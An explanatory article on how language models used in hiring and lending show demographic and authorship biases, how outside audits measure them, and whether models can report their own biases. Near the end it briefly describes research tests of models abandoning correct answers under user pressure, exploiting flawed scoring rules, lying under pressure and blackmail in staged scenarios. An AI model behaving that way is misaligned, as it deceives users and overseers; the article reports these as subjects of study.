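# Bias in language models that judge people, and why a model cannot simply audit itself

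## What bias means when a language model judges a person

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Employers, lenders and universities now use such models to screen applicants, and the verdicts can change with a detail that should not count, such as a first name that suggests a gender or an ethnic group. Outside testers have found many such changes. Asking the model whether it is biased works only if it has some access to what drives its decisions, and telling it to be unbiased works only if it has some control over them. Testing either remedy first requires a testable definition of bias.

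### From an application to a yes or no

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant by adjusting the numbers further, using example conversations, ratings of answers and rewards for completed tasks. Whatever the model has learned about job applicants, or about the word "unbiased", comes from these two stages.

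An employer writes a prompt, which is the text the model receives. It contains instructions to act as a recruiter, a job description, the applicant's CV, and a yes-or-no question. The finished model has no separate rule for hiring, and every token of the prompt enters its calculation, including the name at the top of the CV. For example, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" a probability of 0.30. If the employer's software always takes the more likely token, the applicant gets an interview. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the applicant has a 70% chance of getting one.

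Many systems have the model write step-by-step text before it answers. This stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, can affect the verdict because the model computes the verdict from text that includes it. But the model produces the reasoning token by token like any other text, and may leave out something that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stated reasoning as an output to monitor, without assuming that it records the model's internal computation.

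### Bias, discrimination, error and unequal outcomes

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute in the input. A model is biased in this sense if it interviews more applicants when their CVs mention fluent Spanish, or if it prefers formal writing in a loan application. Such a shift may or may not be unfair, depending on the task. Fluent Spanish is a qualification for working in a call centre that serves Mexico, but it is close to irrelevant for a night watchman in Leeds. Discrimination is a narrower term for bias that is wrongful or unlawful because of the attribute it is based on, such as race, sex or religion.

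Bias is different from error. A model that misreads every annual salary as a monthly one will make terrible lending decisions while treating all names alike. Another model may reject an applicant because of their surname when that applicant would in fact have defaulted, which makes the decision correct but still biased. A lender therefore cannot tell whether a model is biased from its accuracy alone.

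Comparing approval rates can suggest bias where there is none, or miss bias that exists. Suppose a lender's model receives 100 applications from each of two towns and approves everyone whose income is above a fixed cutoff. If 60 applicants from the first town and 40 from the second earn more than the cutoff, the approval rates differ by 20 points, yet changing the town on any single application would not change the decision. The rates differ because the towns differ in income, and the model has no bias about towns. Given the same applicants, a second model that approves 50 from each town has equal approval rates, but it must approve at least 10 people below the cutoff from the poorer town and reject at least 10 above it from the richer one.

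A proxy is a permitted detail from which a protected attribute can be inferred. A model might ignore an applicant's stated race and still react to the name of a college that mostly Black students attend. By the definition used here, that is a bias about the college. Whether it is also discrimination depends on why the college should matter to the decision, which can't be determined by counting approvals.

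### Two standards of "unbiased"

People who call a model unbiased may be comparing it with either of two standards. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes them. Bias can mean the gap between the model's picture of the world and the world as it is, or the gap between that picture and an ideal world in which groups count equally. The paper's example is a prediction that people from developing countries have less schooling than people from developed ones. This prediction is unbiased by the first standard because statistics support it, but biased by the second because the reality it reflects falls short of the ideal.

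Choi and colleagues use the first standard to study how models portray member states of the UN Security Council. They argue that states really do behave differently and that the duty of equal treatment matters less in that setting. They report that machine-learning research generally uses the second standard for demographic groups.

Decisions about people call for both accurate forecasts and equal treatment, and these standards can conflict. A lender wants a forecast of repayment that reflects the world as it is, while the applicant has a claim to the same treatment as anyone else with the same finances. Suppose that people from one district have repaid less often than others, even at equal incomes. A model fitted to that record will give every applicant from the district a lower score, including those who would repay. If the model ignores the district so that it treats like cases alike,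 its forecasts will be a little less accurate. Choi and colleagues cite studies of this tradeoff, in which stronger enforcement of equal treatment made models less realistic. Which standard to use depends on the purpose of the decision, so more measurement will not settle it. An employer who writes "be unbiased" in a prompt has usually not chosen between the two.

Treating like cases alike also requires a view on which details make two cases alike. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) consider only decisions where they hold that the fair verdict is the one made without knowing the person's race or gender. They add that knowing a fact can sometimes make a decision fairer. For example, a two-year gap in a CV looks different once the reader knows the applicant took parental leave.

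### Measuring a bias

The basic tool is a set of paired inputs. Each pair contains two versions of one case that differ only in the detail under test. If the model makes opposite decisions on the two versions, they form a flipped pair.

A test for racial or gender bias should vary only the race or gender of the person described. Christian and Mazor started from an existing collection of decision scenarios and found that other wording changed too. One version called a Black applicant "this young woman, while young", where the version for a white woman had "this young person". If a model judged the two differently, the cause could be race or the phrasing. Christian and Mazor therefore rebuilt the scenarios from fixed templates so that nothing changed except race, gender and the grammar that goes with them.

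Yes-or-no verdicts are a coarse measure. Imagine that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when the CV carries one name and 0.60 when it carries another. Software that takes the likelier token would invite both applicants, and the pair would not flip. The bias is there all the same, and log-odds bring it out. The log-odds of a decision are the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

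- first name: ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85
- second name: ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

The gap is about 0.44 in log-odds. Zero would mean that the name made no difference. Log-odds are preferable to plain probabilities here because the same effect changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. For an outstanding applicant whose probability of "yes" is 0.99, lowering the log-odds by 0.44 reduces the probability only to about 0.985.

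A pair alone does not show whether the first of the two names helps, the second hurts, or both. To find out, a tester needs the blinded baseline, the decision the same model gives when the detail is absent from the input. If the CV with no name yields a probability of 0.66, its log-odds are coincidentally also about 0.66, so the first name adds roughly 0.18 and the second subtracts roughly 0.26. Christian and Mazor used this design on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loans and promotions. Combining each decision with two genders and four racial groups gave 520 prompts, and 65 more omitted race and gender and referred to the person as "they". One of their two models, GPT-4.1, returned somewhat different probabilities for the same prompt, so they averaged 50 calls.

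An average across cases can hide bias in individual cases. Suppose a second invented model screens equally good applicants for two jobs. For a man, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 in both. A woman's name adds 0.5 to the log-odds when the job is nursing and subtracts 0.5 when the job is roofing. The average effect is zero, so a report that gave only the average would show no bias. Yet the probability is about 0.71 for a woman applying to be a nurse and about 0.48 for a woman applying to be a roofer, who loses the interview that an identical man would get. The first woman's advantage does not make up for the second woman's loss. Christian and Mazor make the same point about models that side with the user in one dispute and against the user in the next, so they also report the average size of the shift regardless of direction. Random variation can push that figure above zero but never below,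 so a tester also has to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

When only verdicts are available, testers count flipped pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues compare the number of flips in each direction using a standard procedure, McNemar's test. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs, 60 flip in favour of one version and 30 in favour of the other. The net effect is 3 percentage points, and if flips were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that lopsided would arise about twice in a thousand tries. If the flips had divided 45 and 45, the test would have found no net effect. A model could produce that even split because its verdicts are unstable, or because it has strong opposite biases in different kinds of case. Running each version several times distinguishes these two possibilities.

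An audit must establish whether a detail changes decisions, in which direction, and by how much. It must also state the conditions, because a bias found for nursing jobs may disappear or reverse for roofing jobs or under a differently worded prompt. An admission that "all systems may have biases" provides none of this information. In a self-audit, the model's statements are the evidence and must meet the same requirements as any other.

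### Access and control

A judge has access to a bias if the judge can report it correctly, and control over it if the judge can keep it out of the decision. Either can exist without the other. A teacher may know that neat handwriting raises the marks she gives and still give higher marks for it. Another teacher, who marks strictly by an answer key, keeps handwriting out of the result without knowing that it would otherwise have swayed him. Correcting a bias deliberately requires both access and control, because the judge has to know the bias's direction and size and then adjust by that amount. A judge who overestimates the bias will create one in the opposite direction.

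Psychologists have studied both abilities in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic source on access. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

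In a second experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her and then reported how each fact had influenced each rating. Their reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for her intelligence, where 1 is perfect agreement, but at only 0.14 for her sympathy, 0.11 for her flexibility and −0.31 for how much they liked her. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone reading it. Their guesses were about as accurate as the participants' reports on every rating.

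Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups were drawing on common beliefs about what influences people. They also propose a stricter test of awareness, under which a report counts only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess from a general description. The same test applies to a model, which has privileged access to its own behaviour only if it can report that behaviour more accurately than an outsider with the same information. A model that correctly reports a well-known bias may only be repeating descriptions of such biases from its training text.

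The human evidence is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. Critics have reanalysed the applicant data and found signs that participants had some introspective access. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked people about the causes of their decision process, whereas introspection is properly about the process itself. This objection may defend introspection, but it does little to support self-audit, which requires identifying causes.

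*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger counter-evidence. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reports correlated on average 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights inferred from the choices in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately. So people can have privileged access to the weights they place on attributes they mean to use. But these studies are a poor test of whether people can detect their own bias, because a biased judge of applicants typically gives weight to something he does not mean to use.

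Control requires the ability to decide as if one did not know a fact. Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1975 that people who have learned how an event turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand, even when told to ignore the outcome. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) reviews decades of research in which mock jurors kept using evidence that a judge had told them to disregard. In a jury project of the 1950s, jurors told to ignore the defendant's insurance awarded higher damages than jurors who heard about it without objection. The paper's own second experiment adds little, because the forbidden evidence had no significant effect on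 verdicts in the first place.

People do better when the task is a game. Mazor et al. (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, showed about a thousand players the solution to Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as though they had not seen it. In Battleship, the pretenders needed almost exactly as many guesses as in honest games, and other players could not tell the pretend games from the honest ones. Statistical analysis did reveal differences, because the pretenders overacted. They relied on a simplified picture of how they would have played.

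Nobody can check how a human judge would have decided a particular case without knowing the person's name. A manager who has read a CV cannot read it again for the first time with the name removed. Researchers who suspect employers of bias therefore run correspondence experiments, in which they send many employers applications that are identical except for signals such as names. These experiments reveal differences across the group but do not show which particular rejections the name caused. A language model, however, can be run afresh on the same application as often as a tester likes, with the original name, a different name or no name.

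## What outside tests find

Checking a model's account of its own biases requires an independent measurement of them. In hiring, that measurement usually comes from a correspondence experiment, which social scientists developed to study human employers. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They gave some résumés distinctively White names and others distinctively Black names, then counted the callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the result as 50% more callbacks for White names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, and found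 a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the same direction.

### A test on real applications

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues adapted the method to models. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, which they transcribed. They gave each model the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript, and prompted it to summarise the applicant's qualifications and then give ratings from 1 to 5, ending with an overall hiring recommendation.

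They began by comparing selection rates, the kind of comparison that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires. GPT-3.5's results on the unaltered applications depended on the cutoff. If only a rating of 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. If a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, and even exact ones would not have shown whether the model favoured a group or the group contained stronger applicants.

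To separate the two explanations, Gaebler and colleagues turned every real application into eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Each model rated all 6,408 resulting applications. The researchers changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities chosen at random. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They used a statistical procedure to pick the twenty names in North Carolina voter records that most strongly signalled each group. As a final check, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Most of the exceptions were weaker models that refused to answer or gave an unusable reply.

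The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They rated women moderately higher than otherwise identical men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. The differences were at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread.

Gaebler and colleagues then varied the task for GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, withheld the interview, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. It also persisted when they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. This check matters because the Texas district's racial diversity might have led a model to prefer minority teachers. In the published version, they suggest that the pattern comes from post-training meant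 to correct bias, but they could not test this hypothesis by comparing the same models before and after post-training.

### How many pairs a test needs

In a yes-or-no audit, only flipped pairs, where the model's answer changes, show the direction of bias. A tester who tries ten pairs by hand on a model that flips 10% of them should expect to see one flip, which is almost no evidence of direction.

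The number of pairs needed depends on the share that flip, *p*, and on the net gap the tester wants to detect, *d*. For McNemar's test, a standard approximation is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 × √*p* + 0.84 × √(*p* − *d*²))² / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a gap of size *d* if it exists, at 80%. Suppose 10% of pairs flip (*p* = 0.10) and the tester wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points (*d* = 0.03). The top of the fraction is then (0.620 + 0.264)², or about 0.78. Dividing by *d*², which is 0.0009, gives about 870 pairs. Around 87 of them would flip, perhaps 57 in one direction and 30 in the other.

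Smaller gaps take many more pairs to find, about 7,850 for a gap of 1 point at the same flip rate. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. A tester who reuses one job advertisement for many pairs gets less information than the same number of independent pairs would give, because a quirk of that advertisement can affect all of them.

### Which groups the models favour

Gao and colleagues ran one of the largest such audits, on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether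 to offer a phone interview. They also tested thirteen of the models for gender bias, using 48,048 pairs.

The table below shows Gao and colleagues' results for ten of the models. A positive gap favours White or male names, and a negative one favours Black or female names. The last column gives the share of Black and White pairs that flipped, calculated from Gao and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Race pairs that flipped |
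|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

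GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names and male names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a correction for the number of models tested, and the other four showed no clear gap. On gender, ten of twelve later models favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

Some of these gaps are hard to compare in percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of all applicants, so a gap of about 2 points means it rejected roughly 8% of those with White names and 10% of those with Black names, about a quarter more. In log-odds, calculated from the two groups' approval rates, the gap is about 0.26. Llama-3.1-8B approved 42% of applicants and has a larger gap in points, but its gap in log-odds is only about 0.12. On the same scale, the human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had a gap of roughly 0.43.

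Names can also affect verdicts when the average gap is small. GPT-oss-120b gave opposite verdicts in 2,803 of the 24,024 race pairs, favouring the White name in 1,382 and the Black name in 1,421. Some of these flips may come from opposite biases that cancel out in the average, and others from random variation. Gao and colleagues set the model to always pick the most likely token, but verdicts can still vary because a model can return different probabilities for identical requests, as Christian and Mazor found with GPT-4.1.

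Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models, and think successive rounds of post-training are a likely cause. But GPT-3.5 is the only model they tested from the earlier generation, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that it favoured women and minority applicants for teaching jobs. The two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, and they used different jobs, application materials and forms of answer. If those differences were enough to reverse the direction of the bias, we can infer less about a model's bias from its release date than the headline result suggests.

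Other audits disagree about the newer models too. *FAIRE* (2025), a test of five models on résumé scoring, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were biased against Asian and Black résumés. Gao and colleagues' audit found no clear racial gap in the same Llama model. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. That simulation used retrieval, in which software ranks résumés by how closely their text matches a job description, so its results may not apply to an assistant that answers a recruiter's question. It still shows why testers should look at combinations of race and gender, as VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) also recommends. A model that favours Black women could treat Black applicants well on average and still put Black men at a disadvantage.

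The direction of a model's bias can even change between two questions about the same person. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. They asked separately how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire the applicant, and what salary to offer. Across the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The gap was largest in consulting, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men, and was less than 3 cents on the dollar when all industries were combined. If some of these models had said "I favour women", that would have been true of their hiring decisions but false of their salary offers.

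Most of these tests show the model one applicant at a time. A recruiter may instead ask it to choose between two, which adds another irrelevant detail, the order in which they appear. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested models on pairs of CVs and found biases related to both gender and order. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers showed a similar order bias when they chose among identical stockings.

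### Gaps that cancel out across occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, examines both résumé writing and screening, since applicants now use models to write the résumés that employers use models to read. The researchers' advance plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, set out three conditions, in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or nothing about gender.

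Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, describes an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2. The résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to guess from the remaining text whether each résumé was written for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

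When the models then scored the résumés, the average difference between women and men across all occupations was close to zero. In occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. The researchers traced some of these differences to the wording of the résumés and some to the gender label itself, because the models could score the same document differently when only the stated gender changed.

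Small differences in scores matter most near a cutoff. Suppose men's scores average 75 with a standard deviation of 15, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75. Half the men pass. If women's scores average 2.7% lower, or about 73, only about 45% of women pass. In the researchers' hiring simulation, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through the first screening.

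The models also suggested salaries. When told the applicant's gender, they suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. When only the applicant's name signalled gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with large existing pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 suggested more. Telling the models to be neutral about gender changed little, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores far too much.

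Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. This is plausible for gender, because an audit's average depends on which jobs it includes, and Gao and colleagues searched for entry-level jobs with titles such as "coordinator" and "assistant". The explanation is less helpful for the contradictory results on race, because the study that found these gaps varied only gender.

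Carrasco Farré also recommends auditing each occupation separately. At 870 pairs per occupation, a yes-or-no audit of 98 occupations would need about 85,000 pairs. An audit of numerical scores would need fewer, since the scores in a pair can differ slightly even when the verdicts would be the same. Testers can also reduce the number by grouping occupations by their share of women, as the study did.

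An earlier experiment described by Stanford University (2025) found a similar two-stage effect involving age. When ChatGPT wrote résumés for imaginary women, it made the women younger and less experienced. When it then rated the résumés, it rated older men highest, even though the women's résumés had started from the same information. An employer who tested only the rating stage, using identical résumés under different names, would miss some of the disadvantage, which ChatGPT adds when writing the résumés.

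### Preference for AI-written applications

A test that changes only names and pronouns can't detect a bias based on whether a person or a model wrote the application. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use. They had several models produce a new version of each résumé, then used the same models as judges. When they controlled for content quality, most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones.

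Xu and colleagues put this bias at between 67% and 82% for major models. These figures are probably margins of preference rather than shares of comparisons won, because they also count 28% as a preference for the model's own text. Models were less consistent in preferring their own résumés to another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over those of two other models, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no steady preference.

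In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If 20% of those who wrote their own were shortlisted, about 25% to 32% of those who used the model would be. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Two simple measures reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. One was to tell the screening model to ignore where a résumé came from, and the other was to combine its vote with those of smaller models.

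In a later study, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when everyone uses AI. They took ten job descriptions and chose 50 real CVs for each, half a strong match for the job and half a moderate one. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine ran on their developers' servers, and two were small models that an applicant could run for free on a laptop. The nine server-based models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. The researchers ran every combination four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

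When the judges saw only the letter, they broadly agreed on which models wrote the best ones. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored on average 0.45 above a judge's usual score for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, one of the laptop models, scored 0.53 below it. Once the judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12, and the judges' preference for their own writing stood out more. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own almost no extra.

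These effects are small compared with the gap between strong and moderate candidates, whose scores differed by 2.25 points on average when the judges saw only the CV. But applicants near a cutoff can still lose out. Pagan and colleagues compared strong candidates whose letters came from one model with moderate candidates whose letters came from another. In the worst combination, the choice of writing tool alone put about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates behind moderate ones. Letters from the laptop models ranked lowest in every condition, so part of the disadvantage falls on applicants who don't pay for a subscription.

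The two studies disagree about the cause. Xu and colleagues think that models implicitly recognise their own writing, and they designed their remedies accordingly. Pagan and colleagues attribute most of the effect to ordinary features of style, such as readability and how closely a letter echoes the job advertisement. After accounting for these, they found little sign that judges were responding to any further "fingerprint". They also cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which a tag naming the supposed author shifted preferences by up to 50%, whether or not the tag was true. The cause matters for self-audit because a model that rewards a certain kind of readability might truthfully report that it ignores who wrote a letter, while still putting the users of some tools at a disadvantage.

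AI rewriting can also change who ranks highest even when the screener has no preference for a particular author. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, ranked real résumés by how closely their text matched a job posting, as a stand-in for automated screening. After one round of AI rewriting, other candidates in a pool of 20 replaced more than half of the original top five. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original résumé did not support. Removing or replacing the unsupported content eliminated nearly all of the apparent improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places.

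### Stereotypes formed during use

The biases described so far can appear the first time a model reads an application, but a model can also acquire a bias from feedback on its earlier decisions. Researchers from Princeton University and the University of Chicago tested this with a hiring game from an earlier experiment with people. In the game, as described in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), the player assigns candidates to jobs and learns after each decision whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate belongs to one of four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all candidates are equally likely to succeed in every job.

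The groups in the game are invented, so no player starts with an opinion about them. The candidates are equally able, so any lasting pattern in the assignments comes from the player. Human players still formed stereotypes. If a member of the Tufa group failed as a doctor, they were unlikely to hire another Tufa as a doctor, and they kept such beliefs long after the game ended. Language models given the same game were more likely than people to develop such biases.

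This can happen without any initial prejudice. Suppose that every hire has an 80% chance of success. The player hires a Tufa as a doctor, and the hire fails by chance. The player then tries an Aima, who succeeds, and goes on choosing Aima doctors. After ten of them, the record might show eight successes for the Aima and none for the single Tufa. The record is accurate and appears to support the preference for Aima doctors, but the player has stopped hiring the Tufa doctors whose results could have corrected that preference.

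The effect requires feedback that stays available from one decision to the next, so it can't occur in a screening tool that reads every application in a fresh prompt. It could occur in a tool that keeps notes on how its past recommendations turned out, and an audit done before that tool starts work can't detect a stereotype it forms later.

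## Whether a model can report its own biases

An outside audit can take thousands of paired inputs, and testers have to repeat it when the model, the job or the prompt changes. Asking the model is far cheaper. An employer can type "Does an applicant's name affect your recommendations, and how?" and get a fluent answer within seconds. To replace an audit, that answer would have to be as specific and as accurate as one. A general argument suggests that it usually won't be:

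1. A report is evidence of a bias only if the report would be different were the bias different.
2. A bias is a difference between a model's answers to many inputs, and a model answering a question about itself has only one input before it.
3. Training teaches a model how people describe AI assistants and which answers they approve of. It does not ordinarily reward accuracy about the model's own tendencies.

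If these premises hold, a model's report of its biases isn't reliably connected to its decisions, so the report alone is weak evidence. Self-reports could still be reliable if a model can work out how it would answer imagined inputs, or if a developer trains it to describe itself accurately. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### When a report counts as evidence

Suppose an employer thinks a model is as likely to be biased as not, and the model denies any bias. If 97% of unbiased models and 95% of biased ones would deny bias, the denial raises the probability that this model is unbiased from 50% to only 50.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a sincere-sounding answer can be very weak evidence. An admission is no evidence of bias if biased and unbiased models make it equally often.

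A model's report about itself can be true without being informative. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a self-description to be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on what it describes. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because it learned the phrase in training. A developer could also audit a model for bias and train it to repeat the results. The model's report would be correct at first, but it would become wrong if an update changed the bias and not the report.

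Even when a model describes itself correctly, it can be hard to tell whether the description is grounded in its internal state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts a dispute over temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. One team found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. A second team showed that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

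An employer does not need a model's report of its bias to be grounded. A report that rose and fell with the bias would be useful however the two were connected, provided that it also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by being more accurate than an outsider's guess.

### One input at a time

Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs to measure how far each model favoured Black or White names. A model asked about that bias replies without running those pairs or seeing any application. Even if it screened 10,000 applicants yesterday, it retains nothing about them unless software puts the record into its prompt. By contrast, the people in Morris and colleagues' housing studies had just made 100 choices when they reported their weights.

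A model that produces biased judgments must contain the bias somewhere, but it need not contain a description of that bias. Fluent English speakers say "big red bus" rather than "red big bus", yet few can state the rule they follow. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests that something similar holds for language models. While a model processes a prompt, it computes internal numbers called activations, which contain information about the answer it is going to give. Its rate of saying "yes" across thousands of prompts does not appear in any single calculation. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it by examining activations.

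A model could get around the limit in two ways. Training might store a rough summary of a tendency along with the tendency itself. Or the model might simulate its own decisions by internally working out how it would judge the same CV under two different names. This would be hard, because the simulation would have to be accurate enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

### What training rewards

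Pretraining text includes the claim that AI systems inherit biases from their data, and a model can learn to repeat that claim without learning which biases it has. Post-training then favours the answers that raters prefer. For example, a model asked about its biases might reply that it aims to be fair but may reflect biases in its training data, or that it scores women a fifth of a standard deviation above otherwise identical men. A rater cannot check the second reply and may well find it alarming, so the rater prefers the first whether or not the second is true.

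Developers can train a model to predict whether it will answer a factual question correctly, because they can check the prediction against an answer key. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that such a prediction concerns whether the answer is true, not how the model produced it. Developers have no answer key for a hiring bias until someone has audited the model.

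### Taking the self out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar's study, released in September 2026, directly tests whether a model's self-description is about that model. It uses nine behavioural tests. One measures demographic bias, and another how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rest cover factual knowledge, exploiting a flawed scoring rule, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's policy, passing a customer to a human agent, and harmful acts such as blackmail in staged scenarios. Six of the twelve model entries are small and mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

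Each test has several conditions. In the test with objecting users, the conditions are academic subjects, and the model's rate is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. Blandfort and Pawar measured the rate in every condition, asked the model to predict it, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that often abandons correct answers in law but rarely in chemistry scores near 1 if it predicts that pattern and 0 if it predicts the same rate for every subject.

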